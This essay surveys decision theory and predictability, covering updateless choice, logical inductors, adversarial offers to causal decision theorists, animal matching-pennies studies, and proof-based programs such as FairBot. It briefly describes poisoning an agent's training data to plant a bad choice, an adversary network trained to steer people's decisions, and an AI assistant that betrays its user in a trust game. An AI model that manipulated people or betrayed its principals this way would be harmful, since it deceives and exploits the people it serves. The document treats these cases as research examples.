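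When several beliefs about an agent's choice would be self-fulfilling, anyone who can influence which one the agent adopts can also influence the choice. A programmer can do this to a proof-searching agent by setting the order of its search, and a trader with most of the money in a logical inductor can do it to an agent that uses the inductor's predictions. The post is right about such agents, because the chicken rule and exploration can both protect them by keeping them from concluding too early what they will do.

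*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes a less direct method. An EDT agent learns about its options partly from what happened to agents it considers similar to itself. An adversary could tamper with its training data so that, among those agents, a bad choice appeared to be correlated with good outcomes. For example, the data might show that firms that paid a certain consultant almost never went bankrupt. The agent would then pay the consultant because doing so would be evidence that it would avoid bankruptcy. The adversary could use the same method to get it to do almost anything.

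An agent might try to protect itself by ignoring everything it hears about its own choice. This would stop the man with the $100, but not the termite letter, which leaves open whether the homeowner will pay. The letter works because its arrival depends on a prediction of what she would do, while an EDT agent takes its arrival as given. A manipulator who knows which facts an agent will take as given can look for one that depends on the agent's choice, and arrange for the agent to learn it only when the manipulator would profit. To resist this, the agent has to choose as if it hadn't yet learned the fact, even if it has no doubts about what it will do.

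### Choosing as if one did not know

Updateless choice applies this idea to every observation. The agent chooses a whole policy using the beliefs it had before it learned anything, and then follows that policy. *Embedded Agency* uses a card game to show why this can help. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob's losses are set up so that he does best by stating his true belief.

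If Alice draws a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if Bob knows that she always shows low cards, he will conclude that any hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has a high one, or 50 cents a round on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 every time and she loses only 25 cents. Alice should therefore hide a low card, even though at that moment she could save 25 cents by showing it.

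Garrabrant has a similar problem for agents that use logical inductors. The agent takes 5 or 10 and knows the value of a hidden bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A far more powerful predictor doesn't know b, but can tell what the agent would do in either case. The payoff is

U = (A + b · 100 · Q(A = 5 if b = 0)) / 1000

where A is the amount the agent takes and Q is the predictor's probability that the agent takes 5 if b is 0. So when b is 1, the agent gets a large bonus if the predictor expects it to take 5 in the other case. With accurate predictions, the four possible policies pay as follows:

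| Policy | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take 5 if b = 0 and 10 if b = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Take 10 if b = 0 and 5 if b = 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

An agent that looks at b and then compares its two actions ends up taking 10 nearly every time. When b is 0, there is no bonus, so 10 is better than 5. When b is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if b were 0, which its current action can't change. Exploration doesn't cause this result, because this predictor is strong enough to predict it.

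An agent that never learned b would do much better. It would give the bonus an even chance, calculate that predictably taking 5 is worth 0.055 on average, and take 5. Because the usual agent knows b, it earns less than a fifth of what it could have earned without knowing it. The best policy does use b, but only an agent that chose its policy as if it didn't know b would adopt it. The loss comes from knowing the hidden bit, and the agent could be completely certain of its own choice without losing anything.

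People face the same problem with secrets. If someone refuses to answer questions only when she has something to hide, refusing reveals that she is hiding something. So she may also refuse when she has nothing to hide, even if she sometimes seems rude. Poker players likewise have to consider how the way they play one hand affects what opponents can infer from how they play another.

An agent that could rewrite its own code would also have a reason to replace its way of making decisions. Before it learned b, it would foresee that it would take 10 in both cases, and it would prefer to commit itself to taking 5 when b is 0.

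### When the hidden fact is mathematical

If b is the result of a coin toss, the agent can keep its original 50% probability and use it to evaluate every policy. *Embedded Agency* notes that this makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. If b depends on a distant digit of π, nobody knows a general method for doing this, because the agent would need to return to a reasonable state of ignorance about arithmetic.

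A logical inductor doesn't keep such a state. Benson-Tilsen explains in *Open problem* that its traders learn mathematical facts internally as they compute for longer, which changes the prices. Once they have worked out a digit, the inductor gives no sensible answer about what it would have believed if the calculation had come out differently.

He asks for a "thin" prior, which wouldn't absorb new mathematical facts as the agent computed it more precisely, but would still contain reliable beliefs about what each policy leads to. Having both is hard, because working out what a policy leads to is itself a calculation. More simply, the agent could fix a small set of beliefs once and use them to decide what to compute next. But then we can say only that the agent does whatever seemed best when it fixed those beliefs.

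*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* considers the universal inductor, a relative of the logical inductor that predicts strings of bits and favours those with a short description. The hope was that it could remain unsure of a digit of π because it had been given no mathematics. But a short program can produce the digits of π, whereas a string that matches them for a long time and then differs needs a longer one. Once the inductor has seen enough digits to recognise the pattern, it is nearly sure of the rest, even though it may still be uncertain which theory it is dealing with.

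Even with a suitable prior, the agent would have to reason about what would happen if the digit were different, which is another impossible supposition. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* offers a substitute for updateless choice, but it assumes there is already a trustworthy way to reason about such suppositions.

### Partial solutions

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes running a logical inductor for only a short time and using its early beliefs to choose a policy. The policy specifies how to use what the inductor learns when it runs for longer. In the hidden-bit problem, the early inductor would give b an even chance of being 0 or 1. If the inductor could also judge each policy's results, the agent would choose the policy of taking 5 if b is 0 and 10 if b is 1, before learning b.

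It is hard to decide when to stop the first run. A very early inductor has chaotic beliefs and may choose a foolish policy, but if it runs longer, its beliefs may already include the fact that the agent needs to disregard. Demski himself doesn't expect the method to provide the insight that a real solution would. *Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether anything more complete than this partial version is possible.

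More recent work hasn't removed these doubts. Soto (2024), drawing on joint work with Demski, argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that, as far as anyone knows, there is probably no fully satisfactory way to implement updateless choice. *UDT1.01*, a sequence of posts, presents an algorithm meant for agents with limited computing power. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes learning agents that calculate what each policy on a list would earn in the worst environment compatible with their beliefs, then follow the best one. The environment can depend on the policy as well as the action, which allows for predictors like Newcomb's. But the agents' uncertainty is about their environment, so this doesn't show how an agent could disregard a digit it has already computed.

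### The cost of never updating

An agent can also take updateless choice too far. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) starts from counterfactual mugging, a problem that *Embedded Agency* treats as equivalent to the card game. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays when the coin lands tails.

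Now suppose the predictor comes back every week and makes the same offer based on the same toss. The calculation doesn't change, so the agent pays every week forever. After a hundred weeks it has given away $10,000 because of a result that didn't happen. Demski expects many people to lose patience with this, perhaps sooner if the predictor uses a digit of π instead of the coin.

An updateless agent can also be harmed by the beliefs it started with. Demski imagines one that initially thought it 50% likely to end up in a world of lizards, who richly reward agents whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. The agent is in fact on Earth, but it still chooses its policy partly to please the lizards, so it turns down good bargains. Nobody planted this belief, but anyone who could plant one like it would have lasting influence over the agent, because no later evidence would reduce the weight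 it gives to that belief. Refusing to update protects the homeowner from the termite letter, but it would make this kind of manipulation harder to undo.

Demski considers a compromise in which the agent makes updateless choices but gradually moves its standpoint forward, so that it eventually takes every fact into account. Such an agent would pay the predictor for a while and then stop. One objection is that an agent that expects to update has a reason to rewrite itself so that it never will. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that updateless agents would keep their own design unchanged either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results about when agents keep their properties over time, including agents that follow several versions of updateless decision theory.

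## Does being unpredictable to an opponent protect an agent?

In XOR blackmail, the homeowner's doubts about what she would do didn't protect her. It can be more useful for the opponent to be unsure what the agent will do. In some games the opponent profits only by guessing the agent's choice correctly, so an agent it can't predict is safe.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. One player, here the predictor, wins $1 from the other if the coins match and pays $1 if they differ. If the predictor guesses the agent's choice correctly with probability q, the agent's average result per round is

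(1 − q) · 1 − q · 1 = 1 − 2q

A predictor that is right 75% of the time therefore takes an average of 50 cents a round from the agent. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin that the predictor can't foresee, and plays whatever comes up, the predictor will be right half the time whatever it guesses, and the agent will break even on average. The coin has to be close to fair. If it lands heads 60% of the time, a predictor that knows this can guess heads every time and win an average of 20 cents a round.

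Tossing a coin guarantees that the agent breaks even on average, but the agent can sometimes do better. Against a predictor that always guesses heads, it could win $1 every round by choosing tails. However, an agent that tries to outguess the predictor runs the risk that a better predictor may work out its method.

Until the coin lands, the agent doesn't know what it will play either. It has no information that would let it work out the answer, because a predictor with the same information could then work it out too. But the agent is protected because the predictor can't foresee its choice, and this would be true even if the agent knew the choice itself. Suppose a player tosses her coin a hundred times the night before and memorises the results. She knows all her choices in advance, but the predictor still does no better than chance if it never sees the list. The woman in Damascus couldn't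 foresee how her mental coin would land, but Death could, so tossing it would not have saved her.

### Choices that only look random

A deterministic program can't toss a coin, but it can use a pseudo-random generator. Like the squaring program, the generator applies a fixed formula repeatedly, starting from a number called the seed, so anyone who knows the formula and the seed can calculate the choices in advance.

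Keeping the seed secret helps only if there are too many possible seeds to try. Suppose there are about a million, each giving a different sequence of heads and tails. Each round the predictor watches rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so after about 20 rounds only one or two are left, and the predictor can foresee nearly everything that follows. If the seed has 128 binary digits, a few hundred rounds would still provide enough information to identify it, but no existing computer could try all the possibilities, so the predictor would have to find a weakness in the formula. The program is therefore autonomous only with respect to predictors that don't have the seed and can't recover it.

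### The adversarial offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a sale in which being predictable costs a CDT agent money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her predictions are 75% accurate. The buyer is risk-neutral, meaning he cares only about his average winnings, and he has no coin whose flips she can't predict.

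Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of holding the $3. Its expected value is 75 cents and it costs $1, so he loses 25 cents on average. An EDT agent sees this and buys nothing.

The CDT agent reasons that his choice can't change what is already in the boxes. The seller filled both boxes unless she predicted that he would buy one, in which case she left only that one empty. At least one box is therefore full, so the probabilities he assigns to each box being full must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 50% or more. He values that box at $1.50 or more, so he expects to gain at least 50 cents and buys it. As soon as he has paid, he knows which box he chose, agrees with the seller that it is probably empty, and regrets the purchase.

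Knowing his choice sooner wouldn't help him because, like the woman in Damascus, he would stop preferring any option he was sure of taking. If he was sure he would take one of the boxes, he would prefer the other, and if he was sure he would take neither, he would think both were worth more than their price.

If the agent chooses by flipping a private coin, he gains at least 50 cents on average, because at least one box is full and the coin picks a full box at least half of the time. The CDT agent expected this profit without the coin but didn't get it, because he assumed that the contents of the box were unrelated to his choice. The coin makes that assumption true.

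| What the buyer does | Average result |
|---|---|
| Chooses a box in a way that the seller predicts with 75% accuracy | loses $0.25 |
| Buys nothing | $0 |
| Chooses a box with a private coin | gains at least $0.50 |

The agent who buys nothing may be entirely predictable. A seller who foresees his choice puts $3 in each box. He leaves that $6 behind, but she can't take any money from him. So an agent can protect himself from this seller by being unpredictable or by comparing the options in a better way.

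### Can causal decision theory be defended?

The seller needs very little accuracy, which weakens the objection that nobody can predict a CDT agent well enough. Any accuracy above the 50% she would get by guessing is enough if she adjusts the prize. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3. The buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents, but the box he takes is worth 45% of $2.10, or about 95 cents, so he loses about 5 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in people's moves. It had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

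The defender could reply that the buyer should always have a coin, but CDT would still never require him to toss it. CDT permits the toss only when the two boxes look equally good, and an agent who breaks ties alphabetically also follows CDT. If one box always held an extra cent, there might be no tie.

The seller can also punish the buyer for tossing a coin. She can't predict how it will land, but she can see that he is about to toss it. Suppose she empties both boxes if he takes out a coin. Tossing it would then cause him to lose his dollar, so a CDT agent doesn't toss it. He chooses a box in his usual way and loses 25 cents on average. To be safe, he would have to hide that he was randomising as well as the result.

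Some philosophers have modified CDT so that an agent may choose only a ratifiable option, one that still looks best once the agent is sure of choosing it. Without a coin, none of the three options is ratifiable. An agent could instead judge each option by the worst of several plausible sets of probabilities. Since either box might well be empty, this agent buys neither, though it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This looks like the most promising repair because it prevents the loss without giving the buyer any new abilities.

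Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* defends CDT in a similar problem, the Frustrater, by supposing that the agent is risk-averse. Solomon concedes that risk aversion can't explain all of CDT's problems. This defense doesn't answer the adversarial offer as it stands, because the buyer there is risk-neutral.

### Paying to avoid one's own choice

In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday, so he pays because he foresees that he will buy one.

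On Monday the CDT agent treats his Tuesday choice like any other future event. He knows that he would buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents to prevent it. His forecast is accurate, and paying saves him 5 cents on average because he can't otherwise stop himself from choosing badly on Tuesday. He has still lost money for certain, although he could have kept all of it by refusing both offers. An EDT agent who knew that he would be using CDT on Tuesday would pay too.

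CDT's defenders can point out that people often have good reason to want one thing before an event and another after it. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay in advance to commit himself to taking one box, because his commitment can influence the prediction only before it is made. But Oesterheld and Conitzer note that no such event separates Monday from Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. If the buyer followed the plan he would have wanted to commit to on Monday, he would turn down the 20-cent deal. Following such a plan doesn't help with the original offer, where he makes only one decision.

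### Monkeys against a computer

Animals have played matching pennies against computers that tried to predict them. Lee, Conroy and colleagues (2004), in *Reinforcement learning and decision making in monkeys during a competitive game*, trained monkeys to choose between two targets by moving their eyes. *Neural correlates of economic game playing*, a review, describes how rhesus monkeys responded to programs of increasing strength:

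| The computer's method | How the monkeys played |
|---|---|
| Chose at random | Favoured one target |
| Exploited any preference for one target | Chose each target about equally often, but tended to repeat a choice that won and change one that lost |
| Also exploited links between successive choices | Reduced those links and became harder to predict |

The bias in the first row did not reduce the monkeys' rewards, because every way of playing does equally well against a computer that chooses at random. The monkeys became less predictable only when being predictable lost them rewards, and only in the ways the computer was exploiting.

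*Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games* re-analyses data from only three monkeys, though each made between 28,344 and 70,111 choices against each of two predicting programs.

The monkeys may not have had any internal source of randomness. *Cortical mechanisms for reinforcement learning in competitive games* (Seo and Lee, 2008) reports that a simple learning rule, under which an animal becomes more likely to repeat what has recently been rewarded, accounts well for how monkeys depart from ideal play. If the computer punishes every habit as it forms, an animal following such a rule keeps changing its habits and can look almost random. According to the Yale Daily News, the researchers programmed the computer in a later experiment to exploit this kind of learning, and the monkeys still improved their results over time by countering its strategy.

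### Rats that stopped trying to outguess

Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, asked whether an animal can stop trying to outguess its opponent and choose at random instead. Their rats chose between a left and a right port, and could get a reward only if a computer opponent had predicted the other port. A rat that chose at random, with equal probability, would be rewarded half the time.

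Rats chose between left and right against three computer opponents. The weakest opponent looked for a tendency to go left or right after a particular run of choices and rewards, and acted on it only if it was strong enough. The middle opponent acted on weaker tendencies too. The strongest used boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak trends into one good prediction. When the researchers replayed the choices that rats had made against the weakest opponent, the reward rate fell from 41.6% to 34.4% against the middle opponent and 30.6% against the strongest. But rats that actually faced the stronger opponents made choices with fewer patterns, so they did about as well in their first session as rats that faced the weakest.

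Some rats eventually reached reward rates of up to 60% against the weakest opponent. Random choice earns 50% on average, so these rats must have been exploiting how the computer predicted their choices. Against the strongest opponent, rats averaged about 48%, which is what they would earn by choosing almost randomly.

To test whether these rats were still learning from their rewards, Tervo and colleagues changed the game without signalling the change. The sequence left-left-right now always earned a reward, and a rat that repeated it perfectly would be rewarded on 33% of its choices, compared with about 16% for random play. By the third session, eight rats that had previously faced the middle opponent were rewarded on 23.8% of their choices. Sixteen that had faced the strongest opponent reached only 14.5%, although in the first session they had performed the winning sequence by chance about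 as often as the others.

The rats had protected themselves from the predictor by ignoring their rewards, and they kept ignoring them after it was gone. According to HHMI, the institute that runs the laboratory, some animals got stuck in this random mode.

The researchers then used a drug to silence the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that probably helps animals model the rules of their surroundings. This raised the reward rate of rats playing the middle opponent from 44.5% to 47.6%, because their attempts to outguess the computer had been reducing their rewards. It made no difference to rats playing the strongest opponent, presumably because they had already stopped using the region to choose.

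People also turn to random choice under pressure, but it doesn't always help them. In *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, players tended to choose more randomly after a loss, and those who did so most had the worst results against both simulated and real opponents. The paper suggests that random choice may still be a "safe default" against a strong opponent. This fits the finding in rats, which also did best by outguessing their opponent when it was weak enough. *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game* reports that mice can learn to play matching pennies against a computer, but this is not a replication of the switch that Tervo and colleagues found.

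These experiments measure how well a computer can predict an animal's choices. They don't show whether the animal knows its own next choice. The computer's success rate would be the same whether a rat settled on the left port ten seconds before it moved or only as it moved.

### Steering people's choices

A predictor can also use its forecasts to influence what somebody does next. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in a simple task. They trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the imitation towards a goal, then used the adversary on real people.

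In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiling face meant that they had earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to get people to choose one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game. The imitation was based on the choices of 484 people. In the test, 157 other people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect when both squares have the same number of rewards.

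In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target until the player settled on it. It then assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so they went unnoticed. If the player strayed from the target, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. This strategy depended on a good model of the player. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm, rather than on people, reached only 58% against the imitation of people.

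A player could have avoided being steered by tossing a coin each turn. Over 100 turns, he would choose the target about 50 times and collect 25 rewards on average, wherever the adversary put them. A player who ignores the rewards and strictly alternates between the squares also chooses the target 50 times, so the adversary can't steer him either, but it can predict his choices. If it wanted to leave him with nothing, it could place every reward on the square he was about to skip. So ignoring the rewards protects a player from being steered, but he also has to be hard to predict to protect his earnings.

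In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols and never saw the person's responses, yet people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is small, but it shows that an opponent can exploit general patterns in people's behavior without observing the individual.

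The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor received 20 units and could give any part of them to the adversary, which played the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount given, and the adversary decided how much to return. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them, so knowledge of how people play can also be used to make outcomes fairer.

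Unpredictability would be a poor defence in the trust game. An investor who handed over a random amount would still lose it if the trustee kept everything. An investor who never handed over anything would be completely predictable and would keep all 20 units each round, though he would miss any chance to profit from the tripling of whatever is handed over.

Dezfouli and colleagues recorded what people chose, not what they expected to choose, so some who chose the target may have known they were about to. The adversary could steer them because it could predict how rewards affected their choices, and they could not have learned this just from knowing their next choice.

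### Not listening to the opponent

An agent that can't hide its decision procedure can still limit what information the procedure uses. Suppose a car salesman can foresee how a customer will react to anything he might say, and he says whatever will make her pay the most. If she lets his words influence her, she can end up worse off even if everything he says is true and relevant, because he chose which truths to mention. If she ignores him and decides from the car's price and a mechanic's report, he can't change her decision by choosing what to say.

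This doesn't require her to be unpredictable, since the salesman may know exactly what she will do and still be unable to change it. It doesn't help when the opponent can profit without influencing her. In the adversarial offer, the seller can't tailor what the buyer learns from her, but she still makes money by predicting his choice.

An agent that ignores a manipulator also misses anything useful he says. A car salesman, for example, might mention that the brakes are worn. The customer can still use what he says to decide what a mechanic should examine, but not to decide how much the car is worth. She can also reason about the salesman from facts he didn't choose to show her, such as how dealers earn their commission. Both methods let her learn something from a stronger opponent without giving him full control over her decision.

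Influence may still pass between the compartments. If the salesman knows that the buyer will send the mechanic to look at whatever he mentions, he can talk about the brakes to draw attention away from the rust. She can avoid this by having the mechanic check the whole car, so that the salesman's remarks can only add to the inspection.

### Races to commit

Not looking can also protect an agent from threats and ultimatums. Suppose Ann and Ben each demand part of $10. They get what they demanded if the total is $10 or less, and nothing otherwise. Ann binds herself to demanding $9 because she knows that if Ben finds out before he makes his demand, the best he can do is ask for $1.

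If Ben always demands $5 without checking what Ann has done, committing to demand more than $5 gets her nothing. If she foresees this, she does better to ask for $5 too. Ben is safe because he doesn't respond to her commitment and because she can predict that he won't. If she can't predict it, she may commit to $9 anyway, and both will get nothing.

Ben could also try to commit himself before Ann does. Each then has a reason to commit first, even before thinking carefully about what the other is likely to do. Daniel Kokotajlo has called this the commitment races problem. Both sides risk committing early, while they know very little, to demands that can't both be met. An agent that thinks for longer may do worse, because it may find that its opponent has already committed and that giving way is now its best reply.

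Demanding $5 without looking can also waste money. If Ann has committed herself to asking for only $4, $1 goes unclaimed. Ben would do better to look and ask for whatever she has left him, but never less than $5. He then gets $6 when she has asked for $4, and she still gains nothing by committing herself to $9, because that can't push his demand below $5.

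## When does an agent gain from being predictable or from knowing itself?

In the bargaining game, Ben's refusal to go below $5 protects him only if Ann can foresee it. An agent may therefore want others to be able to predict what it will do, and sometimes its life depends on whether they can.

### A ride out of the desert

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A woman is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't make her pay once they arrive, but he can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

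Once in the city, a CDT agent would keep the $1,000, because paying could no longer benefit her. An EDT agent would keep it too, because she would already know she was safe, and learning that she had paid would only be bad news. If they know this about themselves in the desert, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave them there. An FDT agent would pay, and can truthfully say so. Allowing for the driver's mistakes, an honest payer loses $10,990 on average, while a liar loses $990,000.

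A lie detector tests what the hitchhiker believes about herself, and she may be wrong. A CDT agent who sincerely expected to pay would pass the test, ride to the city and then keep her money, so her ignorance about herself would save her life. Yudkowsky and Soares later restate the problem so that the driver helps only if he predicts that she will pay. Her opinion of herself then makes no difference. The driver could take her even if he found her unconscious, as long as he knew that she always repays people who help her.

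So the hitchhiker must be someone who would pay, and the driver must be able to foresee that she will, but she doesn't have to foresee it. The private coin that protects a player in matching pennies would not help her, because if the driver knew she would toss it in the city to decide whether to pay, he could expect his money only half the time.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is equivalent to taking one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in box B only if it predicts that the agent will leave box A behind when she sees that both are full. CDT and EDT agents would take both, so they almost always find box B empty. An FDT agent doesn't need a blindfold, but an EDT agent would pay for one, because she takes only one box when she can't see inside, and the predictor would foresee this. She would gain from not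 knowing what was in box B, but she could be quite sure of her own choice.

Causal decision theorists such as Joyce reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Even if they are right, it is useful to be someone the driver expects to pay, and a CDT agent in the desert would bind herself to pay if she could. The disagreement is about whether it is rational to pay once she is in the city.

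### Predicting consequences without predicting the choice

The hitchhiker benefits from the driver's prediction without making one herself. But an agent that compares its options has to predict what would happen if it took each one. The diagonal step that Vladimir_Nesov proposes still lets the agent make these predictions and only stops it from predicting its own choice.

Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. Once one player has proved that the other will match whatever it chooses, it can compare 2 with 1 and cooperate. Vladimir_Nesov therefore warns that removing all predictability would hurt both players.

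In a reply to Wei Dai, he suggests that this pattern may be what it means to control an event. Someone deciding whether to switch on a lamp can't yet say whether it will be lit, but she knows it will be if she presses the switch. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player's choice would be like the lamp. If this is right, an agent should want as many events as possible to be predictable to it only once it assumes a choice of its own.

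### Programs that read each other's code

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study programs that read each other's source code and then play the game once. Earlier researchers had found a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and neither player would gain by submitting a different program, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. But adding an irrelevant comment to one copy would make the other defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. Simulating the opponent doesn't easily solve this problem, because two programs that each simulated the other would never finish.

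Barasz and colleagues' program FairBot looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists, and otherwise betrays. Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if there is a proof that the other will. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

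1. By the definition of FairBot, if A is provable then B is true, and if B is provable then A is true.
2. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true. In symbols, □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
3. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable, and both programs cooperate.

The same theorem led the agent to take the $5, but here it leads to a good result. The argument doesn't work as well for mutual betrayal. FairBot betrays when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates. A proof that the opponent betrays rules out a proof that it cooperates only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

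If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can betray FairBot while FairBot cooperates. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this result to present a pair of FairBots as a program equilibrium, since a player who switched to a program that betrays would get a payoff of 1 instead of 2. FairBots can also cooperate if their programmers used different languages, or even somewhat different formal systems. A version that searches only proofs up to some large length behaves the same way.

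FairBot doesn't follow Vladimir_Nesov's plan, because Peano arithmetic proves that two FairBots cooperate with each other, which makes each one's own action provable in the system it uses. This does no harm, because FairBot only applies a fixed test to its opponent. It never calculates what it would get by betraying, so there is no comparison for a spurious proof to distort.

The plan can even prevent cooperation with FairBot. Suppose FairBot meets an agent that has an oracle and follows the chicken rule, and both use Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is sound, the rule ensures there is no proof that the agent cooperates, so FairBot betrays it. When an agent makes its choice unprovable in its own system, other agents that rely on that system can't prove the choice either.

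Being easy to predict isn't enough to earn cooperation either. CooperateBot is completely predictable because it always cooperates. FairBot cooperates with it, though FairBot could betray it at no risk. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate with it and would betray a program that always betrays. PrudentBot betrays CooperateBot but cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, because their choices depend predictably on how others behave.

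For the second proof, PrudentBot needs a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The only reason FairBot betrays the program that always betrays is that FairBot can't find a proof that this program cooperates. To rule out such a proof, PrudentBot has to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

### When the agent can simulate the predictor

Conditional predictions are harder to preserve when one side has much more computing power than the other. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has so much more than the predictor that it can run a copy of the predictor and find out whether box B is full. Whether the box is full or empty, taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more than taking only box B. The predictor can foresee this reasoning without simulating everything the agent does, so it leaves box B empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a much simpler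 program that always took only box B would have received $1 million.

In Garrabrant's example, the agent lost money because a predictor no stronger than itself couldn't foresee its exploration. Here it loses money because it can work out what the predictor has done. Vladimir_Nesov's suggestion is that the agent should make the predictor's decision unpredictable to itself:

1. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent takes one box. It fills box B if it finds one, and otherwise leaves it empty.
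2. The agent reasons for a limited number of steps, M. If it concludes within that time that box B is full, it takes both boxes.
3. If the agent did this, the predictor would have proved something false. So if both reason soundly, the agent doesn't reach that conclusion within M steps.
4. The agent can still look for a proof that box B is full if it takes one box. If it finds one early, it takes one box without reasoning any further.
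5. Because the agent has stopped so soon, the weak predictor may be able to foresee its choice and fill the box.

Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, asked whether the predictor would simply predict that the agent takes both boxes. Vladimir_Nesov replied that the agent should be able to infer that the box is full on the assumption that it takes one box, but isn't supposed to infer this within M steps without that assumption. Wei Dai wrote that neither he nor Slepnev understood this answer. If the predictor fills the box, a step-by-step record of its calculation proves that it does, and an agent that searches all proofs up to the length of that record will find this one.

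Vladimir_Nesov answered that the agent decides before it has time to simulate the predictor. Suppose the predictor can take a million steps and the agent a trillion, but the agent chooses after ten thousand. The predictor may then have time to simulate the agent. This meets Wei Dai's objection, but it means that the agent wins the million dollars by behaving like one with much less computing power.

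It also requires the conditional proof in step 4 to be short. The agent would have to show in a few thousand steps that the predictor succeeds in a much longer search, and the post doesn't give such a proof. The proposal is only a sketch, since one of the open problems Vladimir_Nesov lists is to prove that the agent takes one box and that the predictor foresees this. Demski later suggested choosing a policy from the early beliefs of a logical inductor. This is similar because the agent would commit itself before working out what the predictor did, and it has a similar difficulty in knowing when to stop thinking.

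### Paying to simulate the other player

Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule, but a real predictor may have its own interests and may have to pay for its predictions. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage them. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

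| | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts the AI, Bobble earns more by having it betray her. Alice knows this and walks out, so she and Bobble both get nothing. Now suppose Bobble shares some of the AI's code, and Alice can hire a programmer for $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out what it will do. The AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation, or at least can't act on that knowledge.

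This doesn't lead to perfect cooperation. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and then Bobble would be tempted to betray her. In the cooperative equilibrium, both players randomise. Let d be the probability of betrayal. Alice's average payoffs are

- 25(1 − d) − 100d if she trusts blindly,
- 25(1 − d) − 7 if she simulates, because she walks out when she sees a betrayal coming.

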